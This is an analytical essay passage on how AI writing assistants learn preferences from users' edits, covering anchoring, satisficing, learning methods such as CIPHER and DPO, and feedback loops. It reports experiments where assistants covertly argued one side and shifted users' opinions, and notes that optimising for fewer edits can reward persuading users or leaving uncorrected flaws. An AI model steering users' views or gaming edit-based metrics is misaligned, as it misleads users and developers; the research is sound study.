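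If people edit readable prose less, a fluent draft based on a wrong guess about the user may get fewer corrections than a clumsy draft based on the same guess. As language models write more smoothly, users' edits could become less informative without the drafts getting any closer to what users want. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* didn't test this, and authors may have left readable abstracts alone because they liked them.

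### How far editing undoes the draft

A person who keeps working on a text can end up with something very different from the first version. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomised trials, each with a control group that wrote unaided. In one, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words, and in the other, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each sample had to use OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at least once, but could otherwise use it however they liked. In this half, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers asked it for at least one complete draft.

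Jo and Raghavan measured how similar the texts in each group were to one another, not what any individual wanted. They reasoned that people's texts will become more alike if a single model keeps supplying the first draft. The first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up in". The submitted texts were much more varied, but on most measures of meaning and style they were still more alike than texts by people who had no assistant.

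In the stories, assisted writers' wording ended up about as varied as that of unaided writers, but their plots and style stayed more alike. This is what satisficing predicts, and it differs from the behavior of the participants who cut sentences in Gröner and Chiou's study. The story writers had 20 minutes for one text and were competing for a bonus, while Gröner and Chiou's participants had about half an hour for ten summaries. In the pitches, which had to cover a fixed list of camera features in at most 125 words, the wording also stayed more alike.

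The trials also varied the bonus people could win, which rewarded originality for some and technical quality for others. Among pitch writers with the assistant, those rewarded for originality produced clearly more varied texts and kept less of what the model had written. Jo and Raghavan traced each three-word sequence in a final text to either the model or the writer. The median share from the model was 67% with the originality bonus and 87% with the quality bonus. Stories written for the originality bonus were also more varied, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

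How much of a draft people keep depends partly on what they gain by changing it. Low effort explains this better than a fixed distortion of judgement does. But paying people to be original makes their edits weaker evidence of their preferences, because it gives them a reason to move away from the draft in any direction, including away from parts they liked.

Writers tended to keep either most of the model's text or very little. Those who kept little wrote stories as varied as the unaided ones, although most of them had asked for and read a complete draft, so reading a draft does not necessarily make stories more alike. But the writers chose how much to keep, and those who kept little may have had a firm idea before they saw any of the model's text, since everyone writing a story first had up to five minutes to plan it without the assistant. People with more experience of AI tended to keep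 more of its text, whereas *Accepted with Minor Revisions* found that experience with AI made no difference to how much authors edited.

Abdulhai and colleagues ran a trial in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave their opinions of it. A randomly chosen 45 had no assistant, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini as they wished. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or only for information and advice, and their essays and opinions were much like those of the unaided group. The other 27 had it generate a large part of the text. Their essays were about 69% more likely than the unaided ones to be neutral on the question. These heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them as the people who wrote without an assistant.

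The last two answers show that people can accept a text without recognising themselves in it. An assistant that had only the final essays, or only the satisfaction scores, would have inferred that these people liked neutral, impersonal prose. The researchers learned otherwise only by asking about voice separately.

The neutrality is harder to interpret. Access to the assistant was random, but participants chose how much to use it, and people with no strong view about money and happiness have more reason to let it write the essay. Some of the neutral essays may have reflected their writers' views, while others may have come from people who had an opinion and didn't bother to put it back in. To show that the assistant changed anyone's opinion, researchers would need to ask participants for their views separately from the essay.

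### Opinions that move with the suggestions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 participants to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling them, the researchers had set the assistant to argue in favor of social media with some participants and against it with the rest. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it and keep typing, so they saw the assistant's text in pieces rather than as a finished draft.

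People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that it is good, and people whose assistant was critical were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. If each sentence is scored from −1 for bad to 1 for good, each group's posts differed from the control group's by about 0.29 in the direction its assistant favoured. If the two assistants are treated as anchors at −1 and 1, the anchoring index is roughly 0.29, or somewhat more after allowing for suggestions that didn't take the intended side.

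Convenience accounts for part of this. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and a smaller but still clear 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. As in Jo and Raghavan's trials, people chose their own pace, so the slower writers may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about the subject. Few participants simply let the assistant write. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

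After the writing task, participants answered a survey on their own views. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved answers by a similar amount the other way. These shifts were smaller than the ones in the posts, so anyone inferring users' opinions from their posts would have overestimated how far those opinions had moved.

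Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, for fear that people asked beforehand would stick to their stated opinions. Even these recalled opinions leaned slightly toward the assistant's side. If a product tried to correct for its drafts by asking users what they had originally wanted, their answers could be skewed in the same way.

Only 30% of participants said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it argued against their own view, and only 10% did when it agreed with them. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that good arguments explain the shift, because persuasion should build up over the course of a post and the effect was there from the first sentence. They lean toward the idea that people infer their views partly from what they write. The timing doesn't settle the question, because one good suggestion at the start could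 persuade someone, or they could simply use it as their first sentence.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) finds that a writer with an assistant, who would otherwise search her memory for something to say, spends more of her time judging and elaborating on the assistant's suggestions. This is close to selective accessibility, in which an anchor works by bringing some facts to mind and not others. It would also explain how a writer can compose most of her sentences herself and still arrive at the assistant's conclusion, since the assistant often supplies their subject.

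In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed up the 2023 experiment with two more, on 2,582 people in all. The topics included standardised testing in schools and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. People's attitudes, surveyed after the task, again moved toward the assistant's position. They moved more when the assistant made suggestions as people wrote than when people read the same kind of case as ready-made arguments, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. This suggests that taking part in the writing adds to the effect of reading the arguments. The researchers also tried telling people before or after the task that the assistant was biased, but Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

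Even participants who used none of the suggested text shifted their attitudes toward the assistant's position, according to an account of the experiments quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. An assistant that marked every phrase from its draft, much as Jo and Raghavan traced three-word sequences, and learned only from the rest would still pick up this influence, because these participants wrote every word themselves.

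These experiments found that people's opinions on public questions shifted within a single session, but they didn't measure preferences about writing. They also don't show whether the shift lasts, because the survey came soon after the writing. Researchers could test this by having the same people write again some days later without an assistant and comparing them with people who had never used one. If the draft's influence fades overnight, a text the user writes alone the next day will show what she wanted before she saw the draft. Otherwise, even that text will reflect some of the assistant's guess.

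## What learning methods read from an edited draft

The assistant's record contains only the context, the draft, the final text and perhaps the edit distance between the two texts, so it omits why the editor stayed close to the draft. How much this distorts the learned preferences depends on which parts of the record the learning method uses.

### Four ways to learn from one edit

In the hot-dog example, the simulated user made the vocabulary childlike but kept the question-and-answer format that the assistant had wrongly chosen. Developers have at least four ways to learn from that edit.

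One method is to imitate the final text, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. They adjust the language model's parameters until it gives a high probability to the final text y′ in the context x. This calculation doesn't use the draft, so the model learns the question headings that the user left in just as it learns the "yummy snack" that she added. If the user changes nothing, the model trains on its own draft as though she had written it.

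Imitation can also teach a model to make things up, as Jeong and colleagues found with hospital discharge summaries. Real clinicians' edits are not public, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revise three smaller models' drafts to match what each patient's clinician had written. Training on the revised texts brought the smaller models closer to the clinicians' summaries, but it also increased content unsupported by the patients' records. Their remedy is to split each revision into separate edits, undo those that are unsupported or merely personal, and train on the result. This kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the invented content. But it does not remove retained features and may add to them, because undoing an edit restores the draft's wording in the text that the model imitates.

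Another way is to infer a preference that would explain the changes. In the hot-dog example, the changes suggest that the user likes childlike words and exclamation marks. They provide no evidence about the questions, which appear in both texts. This avoids mistaking the questions for a preference, but it can also miss a preference that the assistant guessed correctly. If a user wants bullet points, gets them and corrects only the tone, an explanation of her changes will mention the tone and omit the bullet points.

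Developers can also treat the final text as preferred to the draft and train the model on the pair. The usual algorithm is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It compares the model in training, π, with the model before training, π_ref, and increases the difference

log [π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] − log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Each term measures how much training has raised the probability of a text. Suppose, for simplicity, that this amount is a sum of points for the text's features, with w_Q points for questions and w_V for childlike vocabulary. The final text gets w_Q + w_V and the draft gets w_Q, so the difference is w_V and training on this pair can't change w_Q. In a real language model the cancellation is only approximate, because the probability of a question depends on the words before it, but the pair still does little to change how often the model writes questions. If the user leaves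 the draft unedited, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

Finally, developers can train the model to minimize edit distance. In the hot-dog draft, the user's new vocabulary adds to the edit distance, but the questions add nothing. An unedited draft has an edit distance of zero, the best possible score. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that a user can leave a draft unedited when it meets only 65% of their preferences, and the assistant then has no incentive to improve. When they gave assistants different subsets of a simulated user's true preferences, the correlation between the accuracy of those preferences and edit distance was only −0.43.

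Satisficing can reverse the ranking of two drafts. Suppose one draft contains a wrong word that takes two edits to fix, and another has a wrong format that takes 60. The user fixes the word but leaves the format, although it bothers her more. The method records two edits for the first draft and none for the second, so it gives the higher rank to the draft she likes less.

Table: what each method learns from retained questions and from an unedited draft.

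| Method | Questions kept in the hot-dog text | Draft left unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the final text | Learned as if the user wanted them | Copied as if the user had written it |
| Explain the changes | No evidence | Nothing to explain |
| Prefer the final text to the draft | Cancel out, roughly | No effect |
| Minimise edit distance | Cost nothing | Counts as a perfect draft |

None of the methods could learn from this one edit that the user would have written plain paragraphs. They may do better with many edits, since some users will eventually remove the questions.

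### How CIPHER works

CIPHER, the algorithm that Gao and colleagues designed for PRELUDE, is mainly meant to explain the user's changes. It stores past contexts, each with a short description of what the user seemed to want. Its two important settings are k, the number of past contexts it retrieves, and δ, the edit distance below which it treats a draft as acceptable. Each round has five steps.

1. **Retrieval.** CIPHER converts the new context into a list of numbers, using a small language model, and finds the k past contexts whose numbers are most similar. Gao and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 5.
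2. **Aggregation.** If k is more than 1, GPT-4 condenses the retrieved descriptions into one short phrase containing the preferences that occur most often. This phrase is the current guess. In the first round the memory is empty, and so is the guess.
3. **Drafting.** GPT-4 writes a draft for a user with that preference.
4. **Editing.** The user revises the draft or leaves it alone, and CIPHER computes the edit distance.
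5. **Inference.** If the edit distance is above δ, GPT-4 receives the draft and the final text, with a prompt asking what the edits suggest about the user's general preferences in style and formatting. CIPHER stores the answer with the context. If the edit distance is δ or less, CIPHER skips this question and stores the current guess again.

The rule about δ solves a practical problem. When Gao and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to explain an edit that had changed almost nothing, it would output that the user had no preference. Storing the guess again makes more sense if the user left the draft alone because it suited her. But if she was busy, or thought the flaws too minor to fix, the memory now contains another copy of a guess she never confirmed. The aggregation step favours whatever occurs most often, so these copies can outweigh a description based on a real edit. The aggregation prompt also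 describes every retrieved preference as "successfully being used", including those inferred after a user had rewritten most of a draft.

The error in the hot-dog example could arise in the retrieval step. When summarising an encyclopedia page, CIPHER sometimes retrieved film reviews on a related subject. The simulated user wanted film reviews summarised as questions and answers, so CIPHER could easily draft a question-and-answer summary for an encyclopedia article about a film.

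After the user rewrites such a draft for children, CIPHER's new entry depends on GPT-4's response to the inference prompt. The response may cover only the childlike language, which would leave the questions out of the entry. But the prompt includes both texts in full and covers formatting, so the response may also include a preference for questions, the same mistake that imitation produces. If the user had been too busy to edit, CIPHER would have stored the question-and-answer guess again without querying GPT-4.

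A wrong format lasted in at least one of the cases that Gao and colleagues print. For abstracts of scientific papers, the simulated user wanted the style of a tweet, with emojis, and never asked for bullet points. Yet the preferences CIPHER inferred by rounds 20, 111 and 193 all include bullet points. The printed descriptions don't show whether the user kept them while editing or CIPHER retrieved them from encyclopedia pages, where the user did want them.

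### What CIPHER achieved

Over 200 rounds with GPT-4 as the user, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries, to 32,974 tokens, and by 73% for emails, to 8,391 tokens, averaged over three runs. Gao and colleagues also tried putting the five most relevant past drafts and their final texts directly into the prompt. Summaries then needed more editing than with CIPHER, at 38,560 tokens, and emails needed slightly more than with no learning at all.

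It is less clear that CIPHER learned what the user wanted. Gao and colleagues counted an inferred preference as correct if it resembled the user's true preference for that type of document more than her preference for any other type. For summaries, the version with the fewest edits was right 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For emails, the version with the fewest edits was right 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and was the least accurate of the four versions they tried. Accuracy varied a lot between runs, so this ranking is uncertain.

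For emails, CIPHER retrieved past contexts with the right type of source document about 26% of the time, hardly better than chance with four types. It still removed nearly three quarters of the editing. The preferences may have overlapped, so that a general guess such as "concise" was partly right for several types. The prompt may also have helped, since CIPHER's drafting prompt asks for "a short email", while the prompts that include past edits ask simply for an email, and shorter drafts leave fewer tokens to edit. A large fall in edit distance therefore doesn't prove that an assistant has learned its user's preferences.

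Gao and colleagues found that failures in the summaries most often came from how GPT-4 inferred the user's preferences from a draft and its final text. GPT-4 often missed that the user wanted brevity, and Gröner and Chiou's assistant later did the same with real people. When the user wanted questions and answers, GPT-4 sometimes inferred only a "consistent format".

A small test of CIPHER used three human editors. They received 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from an assistant that knew the true preference, without knowing which was which. They were told to edit each summary to fit an assigned preference and leave it alone if it already did. The average total edit distance was 211 tokens for CIPHER and 98 for the assistant that knew the true preference. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 77% of the other assistant's unedited.

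Like the simulation, this result shows that knowing the preference saves work. But the test included no drafts from an assistant that had learned nothing, so it doesn't show that CIPHER saved the three editors any work. The editors were also following someone else's preference. The share of unedited drafts is perhaps the more useful result, because CIPHER would store its guess again after each one. If those editors were typical, that would happen in most rounds.

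In a separate comparison, seven people judged 15 pairs of summaries. In 73% of the pairs, the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one written with past edits in the prompt. Judging finished texts avoids the trouble of editing, but it can't reveal a preference for something that neither text contains.

### A mathematical model of the editor

Misra and colleagues change the model's parameters rather than its prompt, and they try to prove how well imitation, preference training and learning from cost can work. If a model π writes the drafts and the user edits them according to q(y′|x,y), then averaging the user's behaviour over all the drafts π might write gives the distribution of final texts, written q∘π.

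The theory needs a target. Let c(x,y) be the average edit distance when the user receives draft y. The optimal model is then

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(−c(x,y)/β)

where π_ref is the original model and β sets how strongly the optimum must resemble it. The best drafts are thus the ones that users would edit least, with some allowance for what the original model tends to write. This is not quite the same as the latent preference. A draft that users tolerate counts in its favour just as a draft they love does.

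The theory's main assumption about users is the *balance equation*:

q(y′|x,y) / q(y|x,y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x)

It means that if y′ is, say, nine times as probable as y under the optimum, users are nine times as likely to change a draft y into y′ as they are to change a draft y′ into y. If a summary has only two possible versions, one in paragraphs and one in questions, and the optimum is paragraphs 90% of the time, the equation holds when users change 36% of question drafts into paragraphs and 4% of paragraph drafts into questions. It also holds when those rates are 9% and 1%. The equation can therefore hold even if users leave most drafts alone, so satisficing doesn't necessarily break the assumption.

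Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, users have at least some chance, γ_min, of ending with the single best text. In the example with the higher rates, γ_min is 0.36. Taken literally, γ_min must be tiny for real prose, because no user is likely to reach one exact 300-word summary from every possible draft. γ_min makes more sense for a single feature, such as format.

From these two assumptions they prove that editing brings the drafts closer to the optimum:

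distance(q∘π, π*) ≤ (1 − γ_min) · distance(π, π*)

The distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no texts in common. This kind of result is known as a contraction, and it follows from two facts. First, if the drafts already followed π*, editing would leave their distribution unchanged because, by the balance equation, changes in opposite directions cancel out. Second, whatever the drafts, a share γ_min of the final texts is the same best text, so only the remaining 1 − γ_min can depend on what the assistant wrote.

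In the two-version example, suppose that every draft is written as questions. The optimum has questions 10% of the time, so the distance is 0.9. After editing, 64% of final texts still have questions, so the distance is 0.54. This is 0.6 times what it was, slightly better than the factor of 0.64 that the lemma guarantees. The anchoring index for format is also 0.6, because 64% of final texts have questions when the draft does and 4% when it doesn't. With only two versions, the factor and the index are always equal as long as users are at least as likely to end with questions after a question draft as after a paragraph draft. A single edit therefore removes more of the draft's error when the anchoring index is lower.

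### Why imitation keeps part of the error

A model that imitates final texts can at best reproduce them. With unlimited data it learns q∘π_ref, the texts that users produce from the original model's drafts. By the contraction lemma, these may still differ from the optimum by

(1 − γ_min) · D(π_ref, π*)

where D is the distance between the original model and the optimum, averaged over contexts. The bound that Misra and colleagues prove for imitation has one part that shrinks as the number of edits grows and another, of this order, that doesn't.

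Suppose γ_min is 0.2 and D is 0.5. For example, the original model might include questions in 60% of its drafts when the optimum has them in 10%. The edited texts may then remain as far as 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from the optimum, which would mean questions in half of them. More edits of the same model's drafts would not lower this upper limit, but users who readily correct the format may get much closer to the optimum.

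Preference training can avoid the leftover error because it uses the direction of each change. Under the balance equation, when two texts y and y′ appear together as a draft and its revision, the chance that y′ is the revision is

σ( [c(x,y) − c(x,y′)] / β )

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the form of preference that DPO assumes, so with enough varied pairs the algorithm can find π*.

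In the two-version example, suppose half the drafts use questions and half use paragraphs. As before, users change 36% of the question drafts to paragraphs and 4% of the paragraph drafts to questions. After editing, 34% of the texts use questions, and a model trained by imitation will use them at that same rate. But 90% of the format changes were from questions to paragraphs. DPO learns only from the texts whose format changed, so the majority that users left alone don't distort its result. It arrives at the optimum, which is to use questions 10% of the time.

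In exchange, DPO needs good coverage, meaning that the logged pairs must include the comparisons that matter. Misra and colleagues summarise this in a constant, C_PREF, and DPO needs more edits when it is larger. If every draft contains questions and no user removes them, no pair compares questions with paragraphs, and more edits of the same kind won't help. This is the same cancellation as in the hot-dog text, but across a whole dataset.

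Their third theorem concerns learning from cost. It makes no assumptions about balance or γ_min, but it requires that the cost be simple enough to estimate and that the original drafts resemble the optimal ones. They analyse a deliberately pessimistic version, which assigns each draft the highest cost consistent with the logs. They did not test this version because it was too hard to implement.

### Strong and weak editors

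Misra and colleagues tested imitation and DPO on summaries and emails adapted from PRELUDE. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the assistant, and a larger one, Qwen 3 32B, played the user. A *strong* user revised each draft to meet every preference on a list, while a *weak* user revised it to meet only a random selection of them. The same text would satisfy both users, but the strong user approaches it faster, which corresponds to a higher γ_min.

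Each kind of user provided 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. Every trained model was then tested on 200 new tasks with the strong user.

Table: average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, after training on edits from each kind of user (lower is better).

| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
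| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and imitation together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for imitation fit the theory. For summaries, learning from the strong user reduced editing by over 40%, while learning from the weak user made almost no difference. DPO did equally well on emails with either user, as expected of a method that relies on the direction of edits.

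On summaries with the strong user, however, DPO did far worse than imitation and worse than no training at all. Its models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before measuring, but a model that repeats itself this way is probably worse in other respects too. The theorem doesn't rule out such failures, because it assumes that training finds the best model for the data. In practice, DPO may learn too little to write coherently because it ignores what the draft and the final text share.

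Adding imitation to DPO helped greatly with summaries, perhaps because it kept the model close to fluent text. But the model then trains on the whole final text again, so it again tends to learn features retained from the draft. With emails from the weak user, the combination did little better than no training.

The last method in the table tries out the trained models on the new tasks and increasingly uses the one with the lowest edit distance so far. It was not the best in any column, but its largest shortfall from the best result was smaller than any other method's. Because it chooses by edit distance, it would also favour a model whose flaws users don't bother to fix.

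Most of the pattern held when another model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user. But on summaries, DPO lost its advantage in learning from the weak user, scoring 0.78 to imitation's 0.77. The evidence that DPO learns better than imitation from half-hearted editors therefore comes mainly from emails.

The weak user is also easier for DPO to learn from than a satisficing person would be. It chooses at random which preferences to act on, so over thousands of edits it corrects every preference many times, including format. A person who finds formats tedious to change will skip them every time, so her edits will never provide the comparison DPO needs to learn her preferred format. A fairer test would use a simulated user who makes the easy corrections and consistently skips the tedious ones.

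Some of the printed outputs resemble the hot-dog error. One user wanted an inquisitive summary with foreshadowing and emojis, and the model trained with DPO and imitation together produced questions and answers. Another wanted questions and answers and got ordinary prose. The model had to infer the document type, so it may simply have confused one type with another.

### How much influence the theory allows

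The distribution q(y′|x,y) allows the final text to depend on the draft, but Misra and colleagues give an example in their appendix where it does not. They use the example to show that their assumptions can all hold at once. The user in it has the same probability of ending with a given text whatever the draft was. Imitating her final texts would recover the optimum exactly.

The proof for DPO has a similar problem. One step assumes that each final text in the logged pairs came from the optimum independently of the draft. Given the balance equation, this is true only if the draft doesn't influence the user. The result could probably be repaired for users who sometimes make the relevant edits, but the repaired version would need more data the more often they left drafts unedited. That seems right in any case, since an unedited draft contributes nothing to DPO.

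Even when a user's wishes are fixed, their edits can mislead these methods if some edits are harder than others. Suppose that half of all users want a meeting summary to include the reasons for each decision, and half don't. Because deleting reasons is easier than writing them, 80% of the users who don't want them delete them from a draft that has them, but only 20% of those who want them add them to a draft that has none. Overall, users remove the reasons from 40% of the drafts that have them and add them to 10% of the drafts that don't.

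The balance equation then gives an "optimum" in which only 20% of summaries include reasons, although half the users want them. If half the drafts have reasons, DPO will learn this optimum, and more data will only make the estimate more certain. These numbers are invented, but Gröner and Chiou's participants did mostly delete, and an assistant that learned from people like them could easily underestimate how much users want included.

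Developers could test whether the balance equation holds by giving comparable users drafts in paragraphs, bullet points or questions, chosen at random, and counting every change of format. They would then multiply the rate at which users turn paragraphs into bullet points by the rates for bullet points to questions and for questions back to paragraphs. If the equation holds, this product must equal the product for the same circuit in reverse. A clear mismatch would mean that no single optimum explains the edits. A match would be weaker evidence, because users who find deleting easier than writing can pass the test and still be misunderstood. Misra and colleagues did not check whether even their simulated users obey the equation.

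### When the draft changes what the user wants

The optimum π* depends on the context x but not on the draft. Under this assumption, a user may fail to reach what she wants, but the draft cannot change what she wants. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the opposite view, that users often don't know what they want until they see the system act. They cite earlier work in which people's standards for judging a model's output shifted as they saw more of it. Their system drafts emails for someone organising a series of talks and turns the organiser's edits into written rules for later use.

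In the walk-through, the organiser has no policy on remote talks until a speaker asks to present over Zoom. He decides to allow it, and the system records a rule. The speaker's request prompted this preference, but he could have formed one in much the same way after reading a draft that offered Zoom unasked, and the recorded rule would look the same.

Suppose users come to prefer the format of the draft they see, so those shown questions keep questions and those shown paragraphs keep paragraphs. The same context then has two optima, depending on the draft, so "the distance from the optimum" has no definite value and the guarantees for imitation and DPO no longer apply. If every draft still had some chance of leading to the same text, repeated editing would bring the final texts toward a stable mixture of formats. But that mixture would depend on how persuasive each draft was, and might not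 match what either group would have wanted without seeing a draft.

Imitation would still accurately describe what users end up with, but only for drafts from the model that produced the data. The data for DPO would contain few changes of format, and those few would come from the users whom the draft had failed to persuade. If paragraph drafts happened to persuade people more often than question drafts, DPO would favor paragraphs as though people preferred them.

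The theorem about learning from cost would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the balance equation. It guarantees fewer edits, and an assistant can reduce edits either by writing what the user would have wanted or by persuading her to want what it wrote.

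## How the error carries into later drafts

An assistant that updates after every edit has an advantage over one that trains once on a batch of edits, because the user's next edit usually starts from a draft a little closer to what she wants. Whether the error eventually disappears depends on how she responds to drafts and on how the assistant uses her final texts.

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and it reduces a text to its length. A user wants summaries of 100 words. The assistant's first draft has 200. She edits each draft into a final text of length

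final text = (1 − a) · preference + a · draft

where a is the anchoring index. If a is 0.8, she cuts the first draft from 200 words to 180.

### Anchoring slows learning

If the assistant makes each draft as long as the last final text, every edit multiplies the excess length by a, so after n edits the draft is 100 · aⁿ words too long. With a = 0.8, the first four drafts are 200, 180, 164 and 151 words long, and the draft after 20 edits is 101 words long. With a = 0.5, the draft reaches 101 words after seven edits. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system with a similar rule for reusing pieces of a user's earlier prompts. When the user keeps rewriting a certain kind of preference, the system stores the rewritten version and gives it priority in similar contexts.

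Misra and colleagues' bound for imitation allows a lasting error because every edit in their analysis starts from the original model's drafts. Here, each correction changes the draft the user sees next, so her corrections accumulate.

Many assistants pool past edits instead of copying the latest, since any single edit may reflect a hurry or an unusual document. Suppose the assistant sets the length of each draft to the average of all past final texts. If eₙ is the excess in draft n, then

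eₙ₊₁ = a · (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n = eₙ · (n − 1 + a) / n

With a = 0.8 the drafts now have 200, 180, 172 and 167 words. After 100 edits about 34% of the error remains, so the drafts have 134 words. After n edits the excess is roughly proportional to 1/n^(1−a), so halving it again takes 32 times as many edits. A user who edits one summary a day would wait almost nine years for drafts of 117 words.

The averaging rule is slow because it never drops the earliest final texts, which the worst drafts influenced most. Giving more weight to recent edits would speed it up but make it overreact to an unusual edit. The error also shrinks much faster when the anchoring index is smaller. With a = 0.5, less than 6% of it is left after 100 edits. Under either rule, the drafts approach 100 words, so this kind of anchoring leaves no permanent error.

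### When the error stays

Suppose a user would write 100 words herself but tolerates up to 30 extra. She cuts the first draft from 200 words to 130 and stops. The next draft has 130 words, so she leaves it and every later draft unedited. Averaging her final texts makes no difference, because they all have 130 words. An assistant with CIPHER's threshold rule would also store its guess again after each unedited draft.

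The permanent length depends on the length of the assistant's first draft. If the same user also tolerates 30 words too few, a first draft of 50 words would have left her with summaries of 70. This would last only if her tolerance stayed fixed, which is probably unrealistic. On a patient day she might cut a 130-word draft to 110, and an assistant that copies the length of the last final text would then keep writing 110 words. An assistant that averages the lengths of past final texts would barely change its length.

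Permanent error can also arise when the user edits thoroughly. Suppose she wants 100 words, the first draft has 200, and she turns every draft into exactly what she currently wants. Each draft moves her preference 5% of the way toward itself, while the assistant closes 20% of the gap between its draft and her final text. After one round she wants 105 words and the next draft has 180, so the gap has fallen from 100 words to 75. It keeps shrinking by a quarter each round. She makes a fifth of the total movement, so she and the assistant converge on 120 words, 20 more than she originally wanted.

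Table: words in the draft, with the number the user cuts in brackets. In every case she originally wanted 100 words.

| Case | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant copies the last final text, a = 0.8 | 200 (20) | 141 (8) | 101 (0) | 100 |
| Assistant averages past final texts, a = 0.8 | 200 (20) | 164 (13) | 147 (9) | 100 |
| User tolerates 30 extra words | 200 (70) | 130 (0) | 130 (0) | 130 |
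| User's preference moves | 200 (100) | 145 (32) | 120 (0) | 120 |

Anchoring matters more when the preference can move. If the user whose preference drifts also edits with an anchoring index of 0.8, she removes only a fifth of the gap each time. The assistant then closes 4% of the gap per round while her preference moves 5% of the way toward the draft, so they meet at about 156 words. Slow learning gives the drafts more time to change what she wants. With no anchoring, an assistant that closed half the gap each round would meet her at 109 words.

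The anchoring index may also rise as the user comes to rely on the assistant. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote with a language model and found that their trust in it generally grew during the session, while their confidence in their own ability tended to fall. People whose confidence fell were more likely to edit passively. Suppose a user removes half of the excess in the first round, a quarter of what is left in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. Even if the assistant copies her last final text each time, its drafts will settle at about 29 words too long.

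### What falling edits can mean

By round 20, three users have stopped cutting: the tolerant user, the user whose preference moved, and the user whose assistant actually learned to write 100 words. The only user still cutting has an assistant that is slowly approaching the right length. Over 100 rounds she removes about 850 words, compared with 70 for the tolerant user. PRELUDE's total cost would therefore rank the tolerant user's assistant far ahead, even though its error is permanent. The comparison is a little unfair because the users differ, but a developer who has only the logs can't see that they do.

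A fall in edit distance therefore doesn't show whether the assistant has learned what the user wants, has changed what she wants, or is making mistakes she has stopped fixing. The shape of the curve doesn't help much either, because the user whose preference shifts produces a smooth decline that looks like steady learning.

Edit counts can also stay level while the share of AI text in the finished piece changes. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that writers made fewer edits with AI suggestions than without them. Adapting the suggestions to a writer's style raised the share of AI text by about five percentage points, but did not significantly change the number of edits. The writers also felt more ownership of the result, so perhaps the adapted suggestions suited them better.

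### Stable points of retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study a more general version of this loop in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its risk model on data that the model helped produce.

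They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining finds the best model for those data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining does not change it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ε · β/γ, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, and β and γ describe how smooth and how sharply curved the loss is. If the product is below 1, retraining converges quickly to a single stable point.

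The word-count model is a special case. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ and ε is the anchoring index a, so the guaranteed factor is a, as in the copying rule. The tolerant user falls just outside the guarantee because, within her range, a draft one word longer produces a final text one word longer, which makes ε equal to 1. If she tolerates 30 words either side of 100, every length from 70 to 130 is stable.

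An assistant's drafts can be stable, meaning that it has no reason to change them, without being right. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers in their formula, the coin would land heads 70% of the time without the forecast's influence. Repeated retraining settles on a forecast of 72.2%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. Yet the forecast with the lowest average error is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Overstating the odds moves the coin further from 50–50 and makes it easier to predict, which reduces the average error by more than the inaccuracy adds. A training objective that rewards few future edits could likewise favour drafts that make users more predictable.

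Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, so their framework doesn't cover a user whose preference shifts. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a form of stability without restricting how the data respond, and applies it to settings where earlier deployments have lasting effects. That makes stability easier to reach, but a stable assistant may still write 120 words for someone who once wanted 100.

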